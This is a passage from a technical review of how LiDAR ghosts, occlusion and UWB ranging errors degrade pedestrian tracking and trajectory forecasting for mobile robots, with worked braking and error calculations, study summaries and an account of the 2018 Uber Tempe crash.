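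$$P(\text{hidden person} \mid \text{no reaction}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.023 .$$

The robot's estimate of the risk falls from 10% to 2.3%, but the actual risk is still 10% because the visible worker can't see into the side aisle either, so their behaviour is not evidence of whether someone is there. The robot can make the same mistake if the worker is looking at a phone.

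The pedestrians in the simulation that Mun and colleagues used follow ORCA, a collision-avoidance rule that assumes everyone can see everyone else. A network trained on them cannot learn that people may be calm only because they haven't noticed someone nearby. These methods would be safer if the robot slowed down when people reacted suddenly, but never sped up because they didn't react.

### Planning for someone who may be there

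Robots can sometimes avoid a person who appears without warning. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) reports one such case from a 109 m run through a shopping mall, where the robot changed course when a pedestrian came round a blind corner. One success doesn't show how often this works. In the warehouse example, the robot would have seen the worker too late, so it has to slow down before it knows whether anyone is there.

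Suppose the robot has 1.0 m in which to stop once it can see round the corner. With the same reaction time of 0.3 s and braking of 1 m/s², its highest permissible speed $v$ satisfies

$$0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{2} = 1.0 , \qquad v = -0.3 + \sqrt{0.3^2 + 2} \approx 1.15\ \text{m/s} .$$

This is a modest reduction from 1.5 m/s, but the calculation leaves out several things, most seriously that the worker keeps walking. The robot takes 1.45 s to stop from 1.15 m/s, and the worker covers 2.0 m in that time. A worker who comes into view 1.0 m from the robot's path reaches the path after 0.71 s, when the robot is 0.27 m away and still moving at 0.73 m/s.

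The calculation also treats the robot and the worker as points. If each has a radius of 0.3 m, the robot has to stop 0.6 m short of the crossing point. This leaves 0.4 m for stopping and lowers the permissible speed to 0.64 m/s. At that speed, the robot would only just avoid this worker, and someone who ran or turned towards it could still hit it. A slippery floor or a heavy load would also lengthen the braking distance.

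Waiting for a forecast before reacting lowers the allowable speed further. Long and colleagues say that STGN-IT can make its first forecast 1.2 s after first observing someone, compared with 3.2 s for most predictors. If the robot waited 1.2 s before starting to react, even the point calculation would allow only 0.56 m/s, and a 3.2 s wait would reduce that to 0.27 m/s. Near a blind corner, the robot should therefore brake as soon as it detects someone and use the forecast later to decide when to continue.

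A more general approach is to plan around a hypothetical person. *OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a pedestrian could be standing anywhere along the boundary of the area the robot can see and set off in any direction at maximum speed. The planner calculates everywhere this person could be at each future step and keeps the robot out of those areas. Every plan must also end with the robot standing still.

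The plan ends with a stop so that the robot always has a safe option. If the next scan shows an empty aisle, the area where a hidden person could be shrinks, and the planner can replace the stop with further driving. If the planner finds no better plan, the robot can finish the old one, because new information never enlarges the areas calculated earlier. In normal driving, the robot keeps replacing its plan and seldom reaches the stop. Firoozi and colleagues also tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small research robot with a LiDAR.

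Their definition of safety lets a plan include contact if the robot has already stopped. They reason that a pedestrian who walks into a stationary vehicle is unlikely to suffer a major injury and is at fault. The exception is reasonable for a small robot in an open corridor, but harder to accept for a loaded cart that stops across a hospital doorway, where a person could fall over it or be unable to get out.

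Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, put the same idea into a filter between the robot's normal controller and its motors. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the area where an undetected person may be, the filter has to keep the robot out of

$$\mathcal{O} \oplus \mathcal{B}(\bar{v}s + r)$$

at a time $s$ from now. This is the set of all points within $\bar{v}s + r$ of the hidden area, where $\bar{v}$ is the highest speed the person could have and $r$ allows for the size of both bodies and for position errors. The filter continually checks whether a prepared backup manoeuvre would keep the robot outside this growing area. If the normal command would lose that option, the filter changes the command as little as possible. In simulated and hardware tests, it intervened before the robot had detected the hidden obstacle.

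The guarantee covers every movement within the assumed speed limit. It fails if someone runs faster than that, or if the software wrongly marks part of the side aisle as empty. It must also be rechecked whenever a new scan abruptly changes the hidden area, for example when a forklift drives between the robot and a group of workers.

### When caution stops the robot

One objection is that a warehouse has hidden areas almost everywhere, because every pillar, pallet and person blocks part of the view. In the example, the robot takes 1.8 s to stop from 1.5 m/s. Assuming the hidden person moves at 1.4 m/s and allowing 0.6 m for the two bodies, the forbidden zone would extend 3.1 m from the hidden area by the time the robot stopped, which is more than the width of many aisles. If the robot is not allowed inside that zone even when stationary, it may have nowhere to go.

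Slowing for each corner is less drastic. If the robot accelerates as gently as it brakes and holds the lower speed for 1 m, each corner adds about 0.3 s with a limit of 1.15 m/s and 1.4 s with a limit of 0.64 m/s. With the 0.64 m/s limit and side aisles every 3 m, the robot would hardly reach full speed before having to slow again. Operators might then be tempted to raise the limit or switch the function off.

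Better planning can make a robot's motion smoother around occlusions. *Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments* (2025) describes a planner that prepares several continuations with the same first segment, which helps keep the motion consistent. In simulation, its peak sideways acceleration was 51.7% lower than that of the comparison methods. This doesn't determine how fast the robot should approach a corner.

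A more direct answer is to accept a small, explicit probability of collision. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, tested this with a simulated car approaching a crossing where a parked truck hides pedestrians. Repeated simulations estimated the probability $\Psi$ that the car would avoid a collision over the next 10 s from each position and speed. While $\Psi$ is at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated risk, the car drives normally. If it falls lower, the controller chooses the acceleration closest to normal that satisfies

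$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} \ge -\alpha\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big) ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The right-hand side is then positive, so the car has to move towards a safer combination of position and speed. In practice, it slowed as it approached the truck and accelerated once it had passed a critical point.

Wang and colleagues set the tolerated risk at 5% or 10% and ran 50 trials in each of five settings. Their controller took between 25% and 51% less time than one that braked briefly whenever the estimated risk was above zero. Each controller had at most one unsafe run in 50. This is good evidence that using the degree of risk can save time, at least for a simulated car, but 50 trials are too few to compare the controllers' safety. Even 50 runs without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate of nearly 6%.

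The comparison also included OA-MPC, which was safe in only 82% to 94% of runs despite its formal guarantee. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the collisions to an inaccurate model of the car's motion, which can lead to collisions even when the planner makes worst-case assumptions about pedestrians.

The probabilistic method requires an estimate of how often people appear. In the main experiment, pedestrians walked at a constant 1 m/s and arrived according to a chosen random distribution, and the risk estimates used that same distribution. A warehouse corner could be almost empty all morning and busy at a shift change. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) proposes a road-vehicle planner that continually updates its estimates of an occluded pedestrian's position and intentions, which may help once there is something to observe. The robot would still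 need a sensible starting estimate for a corner it can't see round, which the operator could get by counting people there at different times of day.

The tolerated risk would also have to be far lower than the 5% allowed in these simulations. A robot that passed 200 comparable corners a day and collided at the maximum allowed rate would average ten collisions a day. Limiting this to about one in a working year of 250 days would require a risk of no more than one in 50,000 per corner. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 150,000 independent trials without a collision, and the simulated people would have to behave like the workers at that site.

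## UWB ranging errors without line of sight

The warehouse worker's UWB tag could replace some of this guesswork with measured distances. The tag measures its distance to anchors, which are matching radios on the robot or the walls, by exchanging short radio pulses with them. Radio passes through some materials that block light, so an anchor may be able to measure the distance to a worker the LiDAR cannot see.

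Each tag also has its own identity number, which helps the robot keep track of each person because the number stays the same even when somebody walks in front of the wearer. In *WiDEVIEW*, Huang, Gautam and colleagues (2023) recorded pedestrians and cyclists around a self-driving shuttle and ran a standard camera tracker on the video. The tracker assigned 491 identities to 231 people.

In the same recordings, UWB detected people hidden by light obstructions such as trees 2 to 3 s before the camera did, and people behind heavier obstructions 1.5 to 2 s before. In the warehouse example, the robot first detects the worker 0.69 s before the collision but must start braking 1.05 s before it, so it needs about 0.4 s of extra warning. A tag would provide that if the shuttle's results carried over to shelving. Those results come from a small number of scenes on and around a university campus, though,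 and detecting a tag early doesn't guarantee an accurate distance.

### How a blocked path lengthens the distance

In the simplest scheme, the anchor sends a message, the tag replies after a known delay, and the anchor measures the total time. The distance is

$$d = c\,\frac{T_{\text{round}} - T_{\text{reply}}}{2} ,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, $T_{\text{round}}$ is the total time and $T_{\text{reply}}$ is the tag's delay. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so the radio has to time the arrival of each message very precisely.

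Each UWB message reaches the receiver several times, first directly and then as reflections from walls, floors and furniture. The receiver takes the first pulse above a noise threshold to be the direct one. If an obstacle weakens the direct pulse below that threshold, the receiver picks a later reflection, and the calculated distance is too long.

Gallacher, Le and colleagues (2026), in *On-device Detection of Wearer-induced NLOS on Chest-worn UWB Tags*, show a recorded example with a person's body in the way. The receiver missed the true first pulse and chose one that arrived 48 ns later, which they convert to a range error of about 14.4 m. This conversion applies the whole delay to the travel time, which is correct for a two-way exchange only if both messages are late by the same amount. If only one were late, the error would be about 7.2 m, still several times the width of a warehouse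 aisle.

A lower threshold would detect weaker direct pulses, but it would also make the receiver register noise as a signal. When Gallacher and colleagues tried this with nothing in the way, the measured distances were too short, and some were negative. They advise against the setting for tags worn on the chest.

Non-line-of-sight (NLOS) errors are dangerous because they usually make people seem farther away than they are. A robot that slows when it measures a tag within 3 m won't slow for a worker who is 2 m away but whose tag is measured at 8 m.

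### When the wearer's body is in the way

The wearer's own body often blocks the signal. Body tissue absorbs UWB signals strongly because it contains a lot of water, so a tag on the chest loses its direct path when the wearer turns their back on the anchor. A worker facing away is also unlikely to see the robot coming. The ranging error changes as the worker turns, and this change can appear as movement in the predictor's input.

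Gallacher and colleagues collected 1.5 million distance measurements from five wearers, in an office laboratory and in a drone-flight cage inside a warehouse. Two turned slowly through a full circle at fixed positions, and the other three walked freely. Motion-capture cameras recorded the wearers' true positions to within millimetres. The team excluded measurements made with the low threshold, which left about 1.05 million.

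In an introductory example with one wearer, 90% of the errors were under 0.16 m with a clear path, but errors reached 10 m when the wearer's body fully blocked the signal. In the larger dataset, the size of the error depends heavily on the radio settings. A longer preamble repeats the opening part of the message more times, which makes weak pulses easier to detect. The table gives errors in metres for the three people who walked freely.

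| Radio settings | Clear path, 90th percentile | Blocked by body, 90th percentile | Blocked by body, 99th percentile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Channel 2, short preamble | 0.21 | 1.40 | 8.85 |
| Channel 4, short preamble | 0.18 | 0.71 | 6.07 |
| Channel 5, short preamble | 0.21 | 6.23 | 12.37 |
| Channel 2, long preamble | 0.22 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
| Channel 4, long preamble | 0.19 | 0.44 | 1.24 |
| Channel 5, long preamble | 0.25 | 2.64 | 8.86 |

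The settings make little difference when the path is clear, so a quick check with the wearer facing the anchor would not reveal a bad choice. Channel 4 with the long preamble is clearly the best of the six, but the long preamble takes about four times as much energy per measurement, and a tag with a flat battery can't measure distance. Of these three channels, the newer DW3000 radios support only channel 5. A warehouse that replaced its old tags with newer ones could therefore get larger errors, and tests of the old tags would no longer be good evidence.

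The drone cage is also more open than an aisle between loaded shelves. The study measures the effect of the wearer's body well, but not the effect of a steel rack full of stock.

### Why the most accurate classifier can leave large errors

One remedy is to detect and discard blocked measurements. A simple method compares the strength of the whole received signal with that of its first pulse. A difference under 6 dB suggests a clear path, and one over 10 dB suggests a blocked path. A second indicator, the confidence level, also checks for signs of a weak pulse just before the one the receiver chose. Other methods apply a small machine-learning model to the received signal. Gallacher and colleagues tested 21 classifiers, including 16 that combine these approaches, and found average accuracies between 85.8% and 93.1%. Accuracy here is the average of the percentages of blocked and clear measurements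 correctly identified.

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, whether the distance is wrong by 10 cm or 10 m. Suppose two classifiers each label 500 clear and 500 blocked measurements. The first makes 70 mistakes, all of them when the wearer is side-on and the distance is nearly right. The second makes 60 mistakes, but in 17 of them it accepts a distance that is 6 m too long. The second is more accurate, at 94% against 93%, but the first is much safer to use.

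Similarly, on channel 5 with the short preamble, the signal-strength comparison was a more accurate classifier than the confidence level in the turning tests. However, the 99th percentile of the error among the distances it accepted was 6.45 m, against 0.19 m for the confidence level. Across all 21 classifiers, that percentile ranged from 0.18 m to 6.51 m.

The gap looks so large partly because a 99th percentile jumps once more than 1% of the errors are large. A steadier comparison is the share of accepted distances with an error over 1 m, which was 3.3% for the signal-strength method and 0.3% for the confidence level. If a robot accepted ten distances a second, it would average one such error every 3 s with the signal-strength method and one every 33 s with the confidence level. The accuracy scores don't reflect this difference, which matters for safety.

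Most classification mistakes were fairly harmless because they were concentrated within about 30° of the body angle at which Gallacher and colleagues changed the label from blocked to clear, where the average range error was under 0.18 m. Accuracy was close to 100% when the body fully blocked the path. The models that learn from the received signal lost up to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy between the turning tests and tests with different people walking freely, so a site would need to test its chosen classifier on its own staff and floor.

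Discarding blocked measurements loses distance information, even if the classifier identifies them perfectly. Between 42% and 51% of the measurements in the free-walking tests were blocked, and a worker walking away from the robot may produce only blocked measurements for several seconds. The robot shouldn't simply ignore them. A blocked path usually makes the measured distance too long, so a blocked reading of 4 m suggests that the worker is within 4 m. That may be enough reason to slow down at a corner, even if the robot doesn't know which side the worker is on. However, the robot would also slow down for people in the next aisle.

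### Outdoor tests with a moving robot

In *Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance*, Varughese, Gorospe and colleagues (2026) drove a four-wheeled Husky robot past a stationary UWB device 12 times. They used three outdoor locations and two distances between the device and the robot's path, with and without a person standing in the way. The table gives the root-mean-square range error in metres.

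| Location | Distance from robot's path | Clear | Blocked by a person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open area | 1.2 m | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Open area | 3.7 m | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Near a building | 1.2 m | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| Near a building | 3.7 m | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Under a roof | 1.2 m | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Under a roof | 3.7 m | 0.49 | 0.47 |

One error nearly quadrupled, but most of the others hardly changed and two fell slightly. A plausible explanation is that when a person blocks the direct path, the receiver uses a strong reflection from a nearby wall instead. However, each combination was run only once, so chance differences between runs could explain much of the pattern.

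The reference distances are also unreliable because Varughese and colleagues calculated the robot's position from its wheel rotations and motion sensors, which drift over time. This may matter in the run with the 1.96 m error. The standard deviation of the error was 0.70 m, so the average error must have been $\sqrt{1.96^2 - 0.70^2} \approx 1.83$ m. The distances were therefore wrong by a fairly constant amount.

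By the same calculation, the average error of a Bluetooth ranging system on the same robot rose by 1.7 m, from 0.88 m in the clear run to 2.58 m in the blocked one. The UWB error rose by 1.6 m. A reflection from the building could have delayed both signals. An error of about 1.7 m in the reference distance would produce similar increases, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

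### From distances to a position

A planner needs to know where the worker is, and a single distance only places them somewhere on a circle around the anchor. With two anchors on the robot, the difference between the two distances gives the direction. If the anchors are $b$ apart and the person is a distance $x$ to one side of the line straight ahead, the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ satisfy

$$r_1^2 - r_2^2 = 2bx , \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{(r_1 + r_2)(r_1 - r_2)}{2b} \approx \frac{d}{b}\,(r_1 - r_2) ,$$

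where $d$ is the person's distance from the robot. With anchors 0.5 m apart and a person 4 m away, $d/b$ is 8. An error of 0.1 m in the range difference therefore moves the person sideways by about 0.8 m. If the robot and the person each have a radius of 0.3 m, this is enough to move someone from directly in the robot's path to outside it. Errors of 0.1 m are normal even with a clear path.

The distances from a tag to two anchors 0.5 m apart can't differ by more than 0.5 m, so a larger difference proves that at least one measurement is wrong. This check would catch many blocked readings, but it would miss a false difference of 0.4 m, which would place a person who is straight ahead about 3.2 m to the side. It would also miss errors that make both distances too long by the same amount, because the difference wouldn't change.

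With only two anchors, the robot also can't tell whether a person is in front of it or behind it. Huang and colleagues put four anchors on the shuttle's roof and required at least three distances for each position. When obstacles interrupted the measurements, a Kalman filter continued the track for up to 6 s. In that time, the estimated position could move 8.4 m away from someone who had stopped walking.

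Many position estimators also assume that errors are Gaussian, meaning equally likely to be too long or too short and rarely very large. UWB distances measured without line of sight break both assumptions. Stirling, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Variational Inference with Non-Gaussian Factors for State Estimation*, instead use a skewed error distribution, so that a distance much longer than expected influences the estimate less than one much shorter than expected. They point out that this is useful even after a classifier has removed suspected NLOS measurements, because no classifier finds every NLOS measurement.

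Their method improved accuracy in a real experiment with many blocked measurements. However, it reconstructed a robot's own path from fixed anchors, using all the data from a period at once, while a planner needs a worker's position immediately. The method also needs some accurate distances to compare with the inaccurate ones. If all the anchors are on the robot and the worker's back is turned, every distance may be too long. Anchors on several walls would help more, because at least one is likely to have a clear path to the worker's chest. Wall anchors are also much farther apart than anchors on a robot, which reduces the sideways error.

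### Combining UWB with LiDAR

UWB can identify an object but measures its direction poorly, so *Moving Object Localization based on the Fusion of Ultra-WideBand and LiDAR* (Shalihan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) combines it with LiDAR, which measures direction accurately but does not identify objects. The software compares successive LiDAR scans to find groups of points that have moved. It then chooses the group whose distance is closest to the UWB measurement, provided the two differ by no more than 0.3 m. A final step finds the paths that best fit the LiDAR positions, the UWB distances and the movements recorded by the wheels.

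With a stationary robot, adding LiDAR reduced the average position error from 0.25 m to 0.14 m. With a moving robot, the error fell only from 0.52 m to 0.45 m. The target was a second small robot that reported its own wheel movements, which a person can't do. The results support adding LiDAR, but they don't show how well the method would locate a worker.

The 0.3 m rule is sensible when the UWB distance is right. If the wearer's body makes the distance 1 m too long, the rule rejects the real worker, even though the LiDAR detects them clearly. If another person is walking about 1 m farther away, the software may attach the worker's identity to that person. A safer design would treat everyone the LiDAR detects as someone to avoid, and use UWB only to identify people or to add those who are out of sight.

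How much the second sensor helps depends on what is in the way. The wearer's body blocks the radio but not the LiDAR. Light cover, such as trees, can block the LiDAR but not the radio. Huang and colleagues lost only 5% as many UWB measurements for people behind trees as for cyclists behind a building, although the cyclists were also moving faster. A loaded steel shelf or another person standing between the robot and the worker can block both sensors.

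These shared failures greatly reduce the benefit of having two sensors. Suppose each one misses the worker at 2% of corners. If the failures were independent, both would miss the worker at 0.04% of corners, or one in 2,500. But if half of each sensor's failures happen at the same corners, because the shelves there block both, the robot misses the worker at 1% of corners or more. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this overlap.

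Both sensors can also measure the same wrong distance. In the earlier example with the glass partition, the LiDAR measured 3.78 m to the real worker and 5.13 m to the ghost. Suppose the worker's body blocks the direct radio signal while a reflection from the same glass reaches the tag on their chest. The radio signal then follows the same reflected path as the laser pulse. With both sensors at the same point on the robot, UWB would also measure 5.13 m, and the rule would select the ghost and reject the real worker.

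Shalihan and colleagues check whether the chosen object is moving in a plausible direction, and the ghost would fail this check because it walks the opposite way. As they describe it, however, they discard only the direction of an object that fails and keep its position. None of these studies tested such a case. It is probably uncommon, since it needs glass that reflects both signals and a worker facing the right way. Still, its possibility means agreement between the sensors doesn't prove that a person is real. A map that includes the glass would still expose the error.

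### Crowds and people without tags

In a crowd, both the wearer's body and other people's bodies can block the signal. In *Collecting Human Motion Data in Large and Occlusion-Prone Environments using Ultra-Wideband Localization*, Kaden, Hilger and colleagues (2025) set out to test UWB in crowded places. They recorded over two hours of people walking around a mock museum, with up to nine anchors on the walls and motion-capture cameras for reference. At most four people took part at once, far fewer than in a dense crowd.

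Kaden and colleagues report only one accuracy figure, an average error of 0.41 m, from one minute of one person holding a phone. An error of that size would be in the predictor's input before any forecasting. They leave the full evaluation to future work, so they don't yet report how accuracy changes as more people enter the room. The number of tags can also be limited. Each anchor in the kit that Huang and colleagues used could communicate with at most eight.

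UWB gives no information about people without a working tag, such as a patient in a hospital corridor or a worker who left theirs in a locker. It can't distinguish an aisle with an untagged person in it from an empty one, so a robot should not treat the lack of a tag response as a reason to speed up. Suppose a robot passes 200 blind corners a day, someone is about to step out at 10% of them, and 5% of those people have no working tag. The robot will then meet one such person a day on average.

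## How sensor errors become forecast errors

A 10 cm error in a worker's measured position can shift the forecast by 10 cm or by more than a metre. The size of the shift depends largely on how the error changes between measurements, because a predictor infers speed and direction from changes in measured position and extends them several seconds ahead.

### Extending a straight line

The effect is easiest to calculate for a predictor that assumes people keep walking in a straight line at constant speed. As in the usual benchmark, it has eight positions 0.4 s apart and forecasts 12 steps, or 4.8 s, ahead. If it takes the velocity from the last two positions, $x_{-1}$ and $x_0$, the forecast is

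$$\hat{y}_{12} = x_0 + 12\,(x_0 - x_{-1}) = 13\,x_0 - 12\,x_{-1} .$$

Suppose each measured position has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m along each axis. The forecast then has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{13^2 + 12^2} \approx 1.77$ m per axis, almost 18 times as large.

Fitting a line to all eight positions works much better. With measurement noise $\sigma$, the standard deviation of a forecast $h$ steps ahead is

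$$\sigma_h = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{8} + \frac{(h+3.5)^2}{42}} ,$$

where 3.5 is the number of steps from the middle of the history to its end, and 42 is the sum of the squared distances of the eight positions from the middle. For $h = 12$ this gives 0.24 m. The random errors partly cancel, so no single bad position has much influence on the estimated velocity.

Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel. If every position is 1 m too far to the left, the velocity is correct, but the forecast is also 1 m too far to the left. If the error grows steadily from 0 to 1 m over the eight positions, it adds a false velocity to the fitted line. The error is 1 m at the end of the history and grows by 1/7 m with each forecast step, reaching $1 + 12/7 \approx 2.71$ m after 12 steps. Taking more measurements in the same 2.8 s wouldn't help, because they would follow the same false trend.

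If a worker wears a UWB tag on their chest and slowly turns their back to the robot, the position error could grow steadily. An error that grows to 1 m over 2.8 s adds a false speed of 0.36 m/s.

The table gives the forecast error in metres. For random noise, it is the standard deviation per axis.

| Error in the measured positions | Forecast method | 2.0 s ahead | 4.8 s ahead |
|---|---|---:|---:|
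| Random, 0.1 m | Last two positions | 0.78 | 1.77 |
| Random, 0.1 m | Line through eight | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Constant, 1 m | Line through eight | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Growing from 0 to 1 m | Line through eight | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| 1 m in the newest position only | Line through eight | 0.83 | 1.42 |

The 2.0 s column matters more for braking in the warehouse example because the robot takes 1.8 s to stop. The errors are smaller at 2.0 s, but a false trend can still shift the worker's predicted position from the robot's path to well outside it.

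A learned predictor need not follow these formulas. It may have learned that people don't move 3 m in 0.4 s, and so discount a measurement that implies they did. It may also react more strongly than straight-line extrapolation does, for example by forecasting a turn. A model trained only on clean tracks gains little accuracy from averaging over past steps, because the latest step is already a good guide to the person's velocity, so it could amplify noise much as the two-position method does. Developers have to test how a model responds by giving it faulty histories and measuring its forecasts.

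### Six forms of track error

Since the predictor usually receives only the track, it is useful to classify errors by their form in the track:

- Jitter is random scatter that changes with every measurement.
- Drift is an error that persists and changes slowly, if at all.
- A jump is a sudden large displacement.
- A gap is a run of missing positions.
- An identity switch continues one person's track on another person.
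- A false person is a track with nobody behind it.

Each of the three sensing failures can produce several of these forms. The table gives plausible examples based on the mechanisms in the previous sections.

| Form | LiDAR ghosts | Occlusion | UWB without line of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Broken reflections | Few visible points | Small range errors, enlarged sideways |
| Drift | Reflected points gradually mix with a real person's | More of a person comes into view | The wearer turns slowly |
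| Jump | The tracker matches a ghost to a real person | A box suddenly hides the feet from a camera | The receiver switches to a reflection |
| Gap | A ghost filter deletes a real person's points | A person walks behind a pillar | The software discards blocked measurements |
| Identity switch | A hidden worker's track continues on their reflection | Two people cross | The software attaches a tag to the wrong person |
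| False person | A reflection gets its own track | A track continues after the person has left | A misplaced tag appears as a second worker |

A person whom the robot has never detected isn't in the table, because there is no track to contain an error.

Correcting one form of sensor error can make another worse. Averaging reduces jitter, but it spreads a jump over several positions and makes it look like movement. A filter that rejects sudden displacements removes the jump but leaves a gap. It may also reject correct measurements of someone who has started to run.

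An identity switch can produce a forecast that fits neither person. Suppose two workers walk side by side, 1 m apart, and the track moves from the first to the second after four of the eight positions. The fitted line has a sideways speed of 0.48 m/s, although both workers are walking straight ahead. The position forecast 4.8 s ahead is 3.45 m to the side of the first worker and 2.45 m to the side of the second.

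When positions are missing, the forecast depends heavily on how the software fills the gap. Aslam and colleagues repeat the first observed position when the history is too short. Suppose a worker walking at 1.4 m/s has just come into view, and the robot has measured three positions. If the other five are copies of the first, a line fitted to all eight puts the worker 2.6 m too far back after 2 s. A line fitted to only the three measured positions would avoid this error. Aslam and colleagues' neural network may have learned to handle padded histories better than a fitted line does, but the example is a reason to check.

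False pedestrian detections also create a problem for evaluation. ADE and FDE compare a forecast with the person's true path, and a false detection has no true path. If a test set includes only real people, forecasts for false detections don't affect the score, even though they will make the robot brake.

### The Tempe crash and a discarded history

Software can also create a gap when the sensors have not. In the clearest documented case, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driving system detected her 5.6 s before the impact and tracked her until it happened, but did not predict her path correctly.

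The system labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then forecast the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system ignored its earlier positions when making the next forecast.

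NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the system recorded as the car approached.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
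| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The woman was walking across the lanes throughout. Her successive positions showed this sideways movement, but the system alternated between two forecasts that both omitted it. By the time the system detected the danger, avoiding her would have required harder braking or steering than its design allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent violent reactions to false alarms.

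Keeping the history might not have been enough to prevent the crash. The system never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB also found that the human operator, who was looking down for most of the last 6 s, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been paying attention.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It then ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version and reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 s, and began braking more than 4 s, before the original time of impact. The newer version included other changes, so Uber's simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

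An indoor robot could make the same mistake with a worker whose label alternates between "person" and "trolley". A safer design would attach the motion history to the object, so that a change of label doesn't erase evidence that the object is moving. The label could still influence the forecast.

### Earlier ways to handle uncertain tracks

Many trackers estimate the uncertainty of each position, but most predictors receive only the position. In *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) added the uncertainty to the input of Trajectron++, a learned predictor that outputs a probability distribution over future positions. They argue that this isn't enough because the usual training method encourages overconfidence. It rewards the model for giving the true future position a high probability density, and the reward is highest for an extremely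 narrow distribution centred on that position.

They therefore added a second training objective, which compares the predicted distribution with one centred on the true position and as wide as the tracker's uncertainty. On ETH/UCY, the regions that should contain 86% of true positions 4.8 s ahead contained 27% with the original model and 68% with the new objective. The average FDE rose from 1.13 m to 1.16 m.

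In the pedestrian test, Ivanovic and colleagues obtained the uncertainty by running a Kalman filter on the true positions, so the test didn't include real sensing errors. They also ran a test with a real LiDAR detector and tracker on road data, but reported results only for vehicles. At 3 s, the same kind of region contained 55% of true positions for the model trained with the new objective, compared with 15% for the original model. This supports the new objective, although its regions were still much too small.

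Another approach lets the predictor use several possible matches between detections. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) combines information from several plausible earlier detections, weighting each by how well it fits. If the latest detection is badly misplaced, the model can give more weight to older ones. With four detectors for road scenes, this improved 3 s forecasts of nonlinear paths by a modest 3.2% to 4.1%.

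*RealTraj* (Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma, 2024) removes the tracker. Its model receives all recent detections of everyone in the scene, without identity numbers, and forecasts the path of one person detected in the latest frame. The model first trains on 2,000 simulated scenes, where it learns to restore missing positions, remove noise and identify which detections belong to the same person.

On the mobile-robot dataset JRDB, the model's average displacement error (ADE) was 0.36 m with complete detections, 0.42 m with missing detections and 0.43 m with added position noise. When the model learned only forecasting in the simulated scenes, without the three repair exercises, the errors were 0.42 m, 0.53 m and 0.70 m, respectively. The exercises therefore reduced the error most when noise was added, although the missing and noisy detections in this test were artificial.

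Simulated identity switches had no effect on *RealTraj* because the model never receives identities. It must still match detections to people across frames, and it could confuse two people who cross even without a tracker error. Like most predictors, it also makes no forecast for a person hidden in the latest frame.

### Training on realistic tracking errors

Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, combine uncertainty inputs with training on tracking errors. They adapted three existing predictors (VISTA, MART and SingularTrajectory) and used two collections of surveillance video, Oxford Town Centre and VIRAT, training on the first 80% of each video and testing on the rest. In the main tests, the predictors received histories from a real tracker, BoT-SORT, without manual correction.

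Each position in a history becomes a Gaussian distribution, described by two coordinates, two standard deviations and a correlation. The tracker may have several detections that could belong to the person. If detection $k$ has position $\mu_k$, uncertainty $\Sigma_k$ and matching weight $w_k$, the mean is $\mu = \sum_k w_k\mu_k$ and the total uncertainty is

$$\Sigma = \sum_k w_k\Sigma_k + \sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top} .$$

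The first term is the average uncertainty about where each detection is. The second is large when the detections that could be the right person are far apart. If two detections are 1 m apart and equally likely, the second term alone gives a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The mean is halfway between them, where there may be nobody. The larger uncertainty indicates to the predictor that this position is unreliable, but doesn't correct it.

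The first term is a rough guide to which positions the predictor should trust less. It sets the standard deviation in each direction to the size of the detection box when the detector is fully confident, and to twice that size when its confidence is 0.25. Da Silva Martins and colleagues say explicitly that these are not calibrated estimates of detector error.

The second part of the method adds realistic errors to clean training tracks. Tracker errors tend to persist, partly because filters smooth them over time. To imitate this, the team generates noise with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each error is partly inherited from the last one:

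$$n_{t+1} = (1-\theta\,\Delta t)\,n_t + \sigma_i\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t .$$

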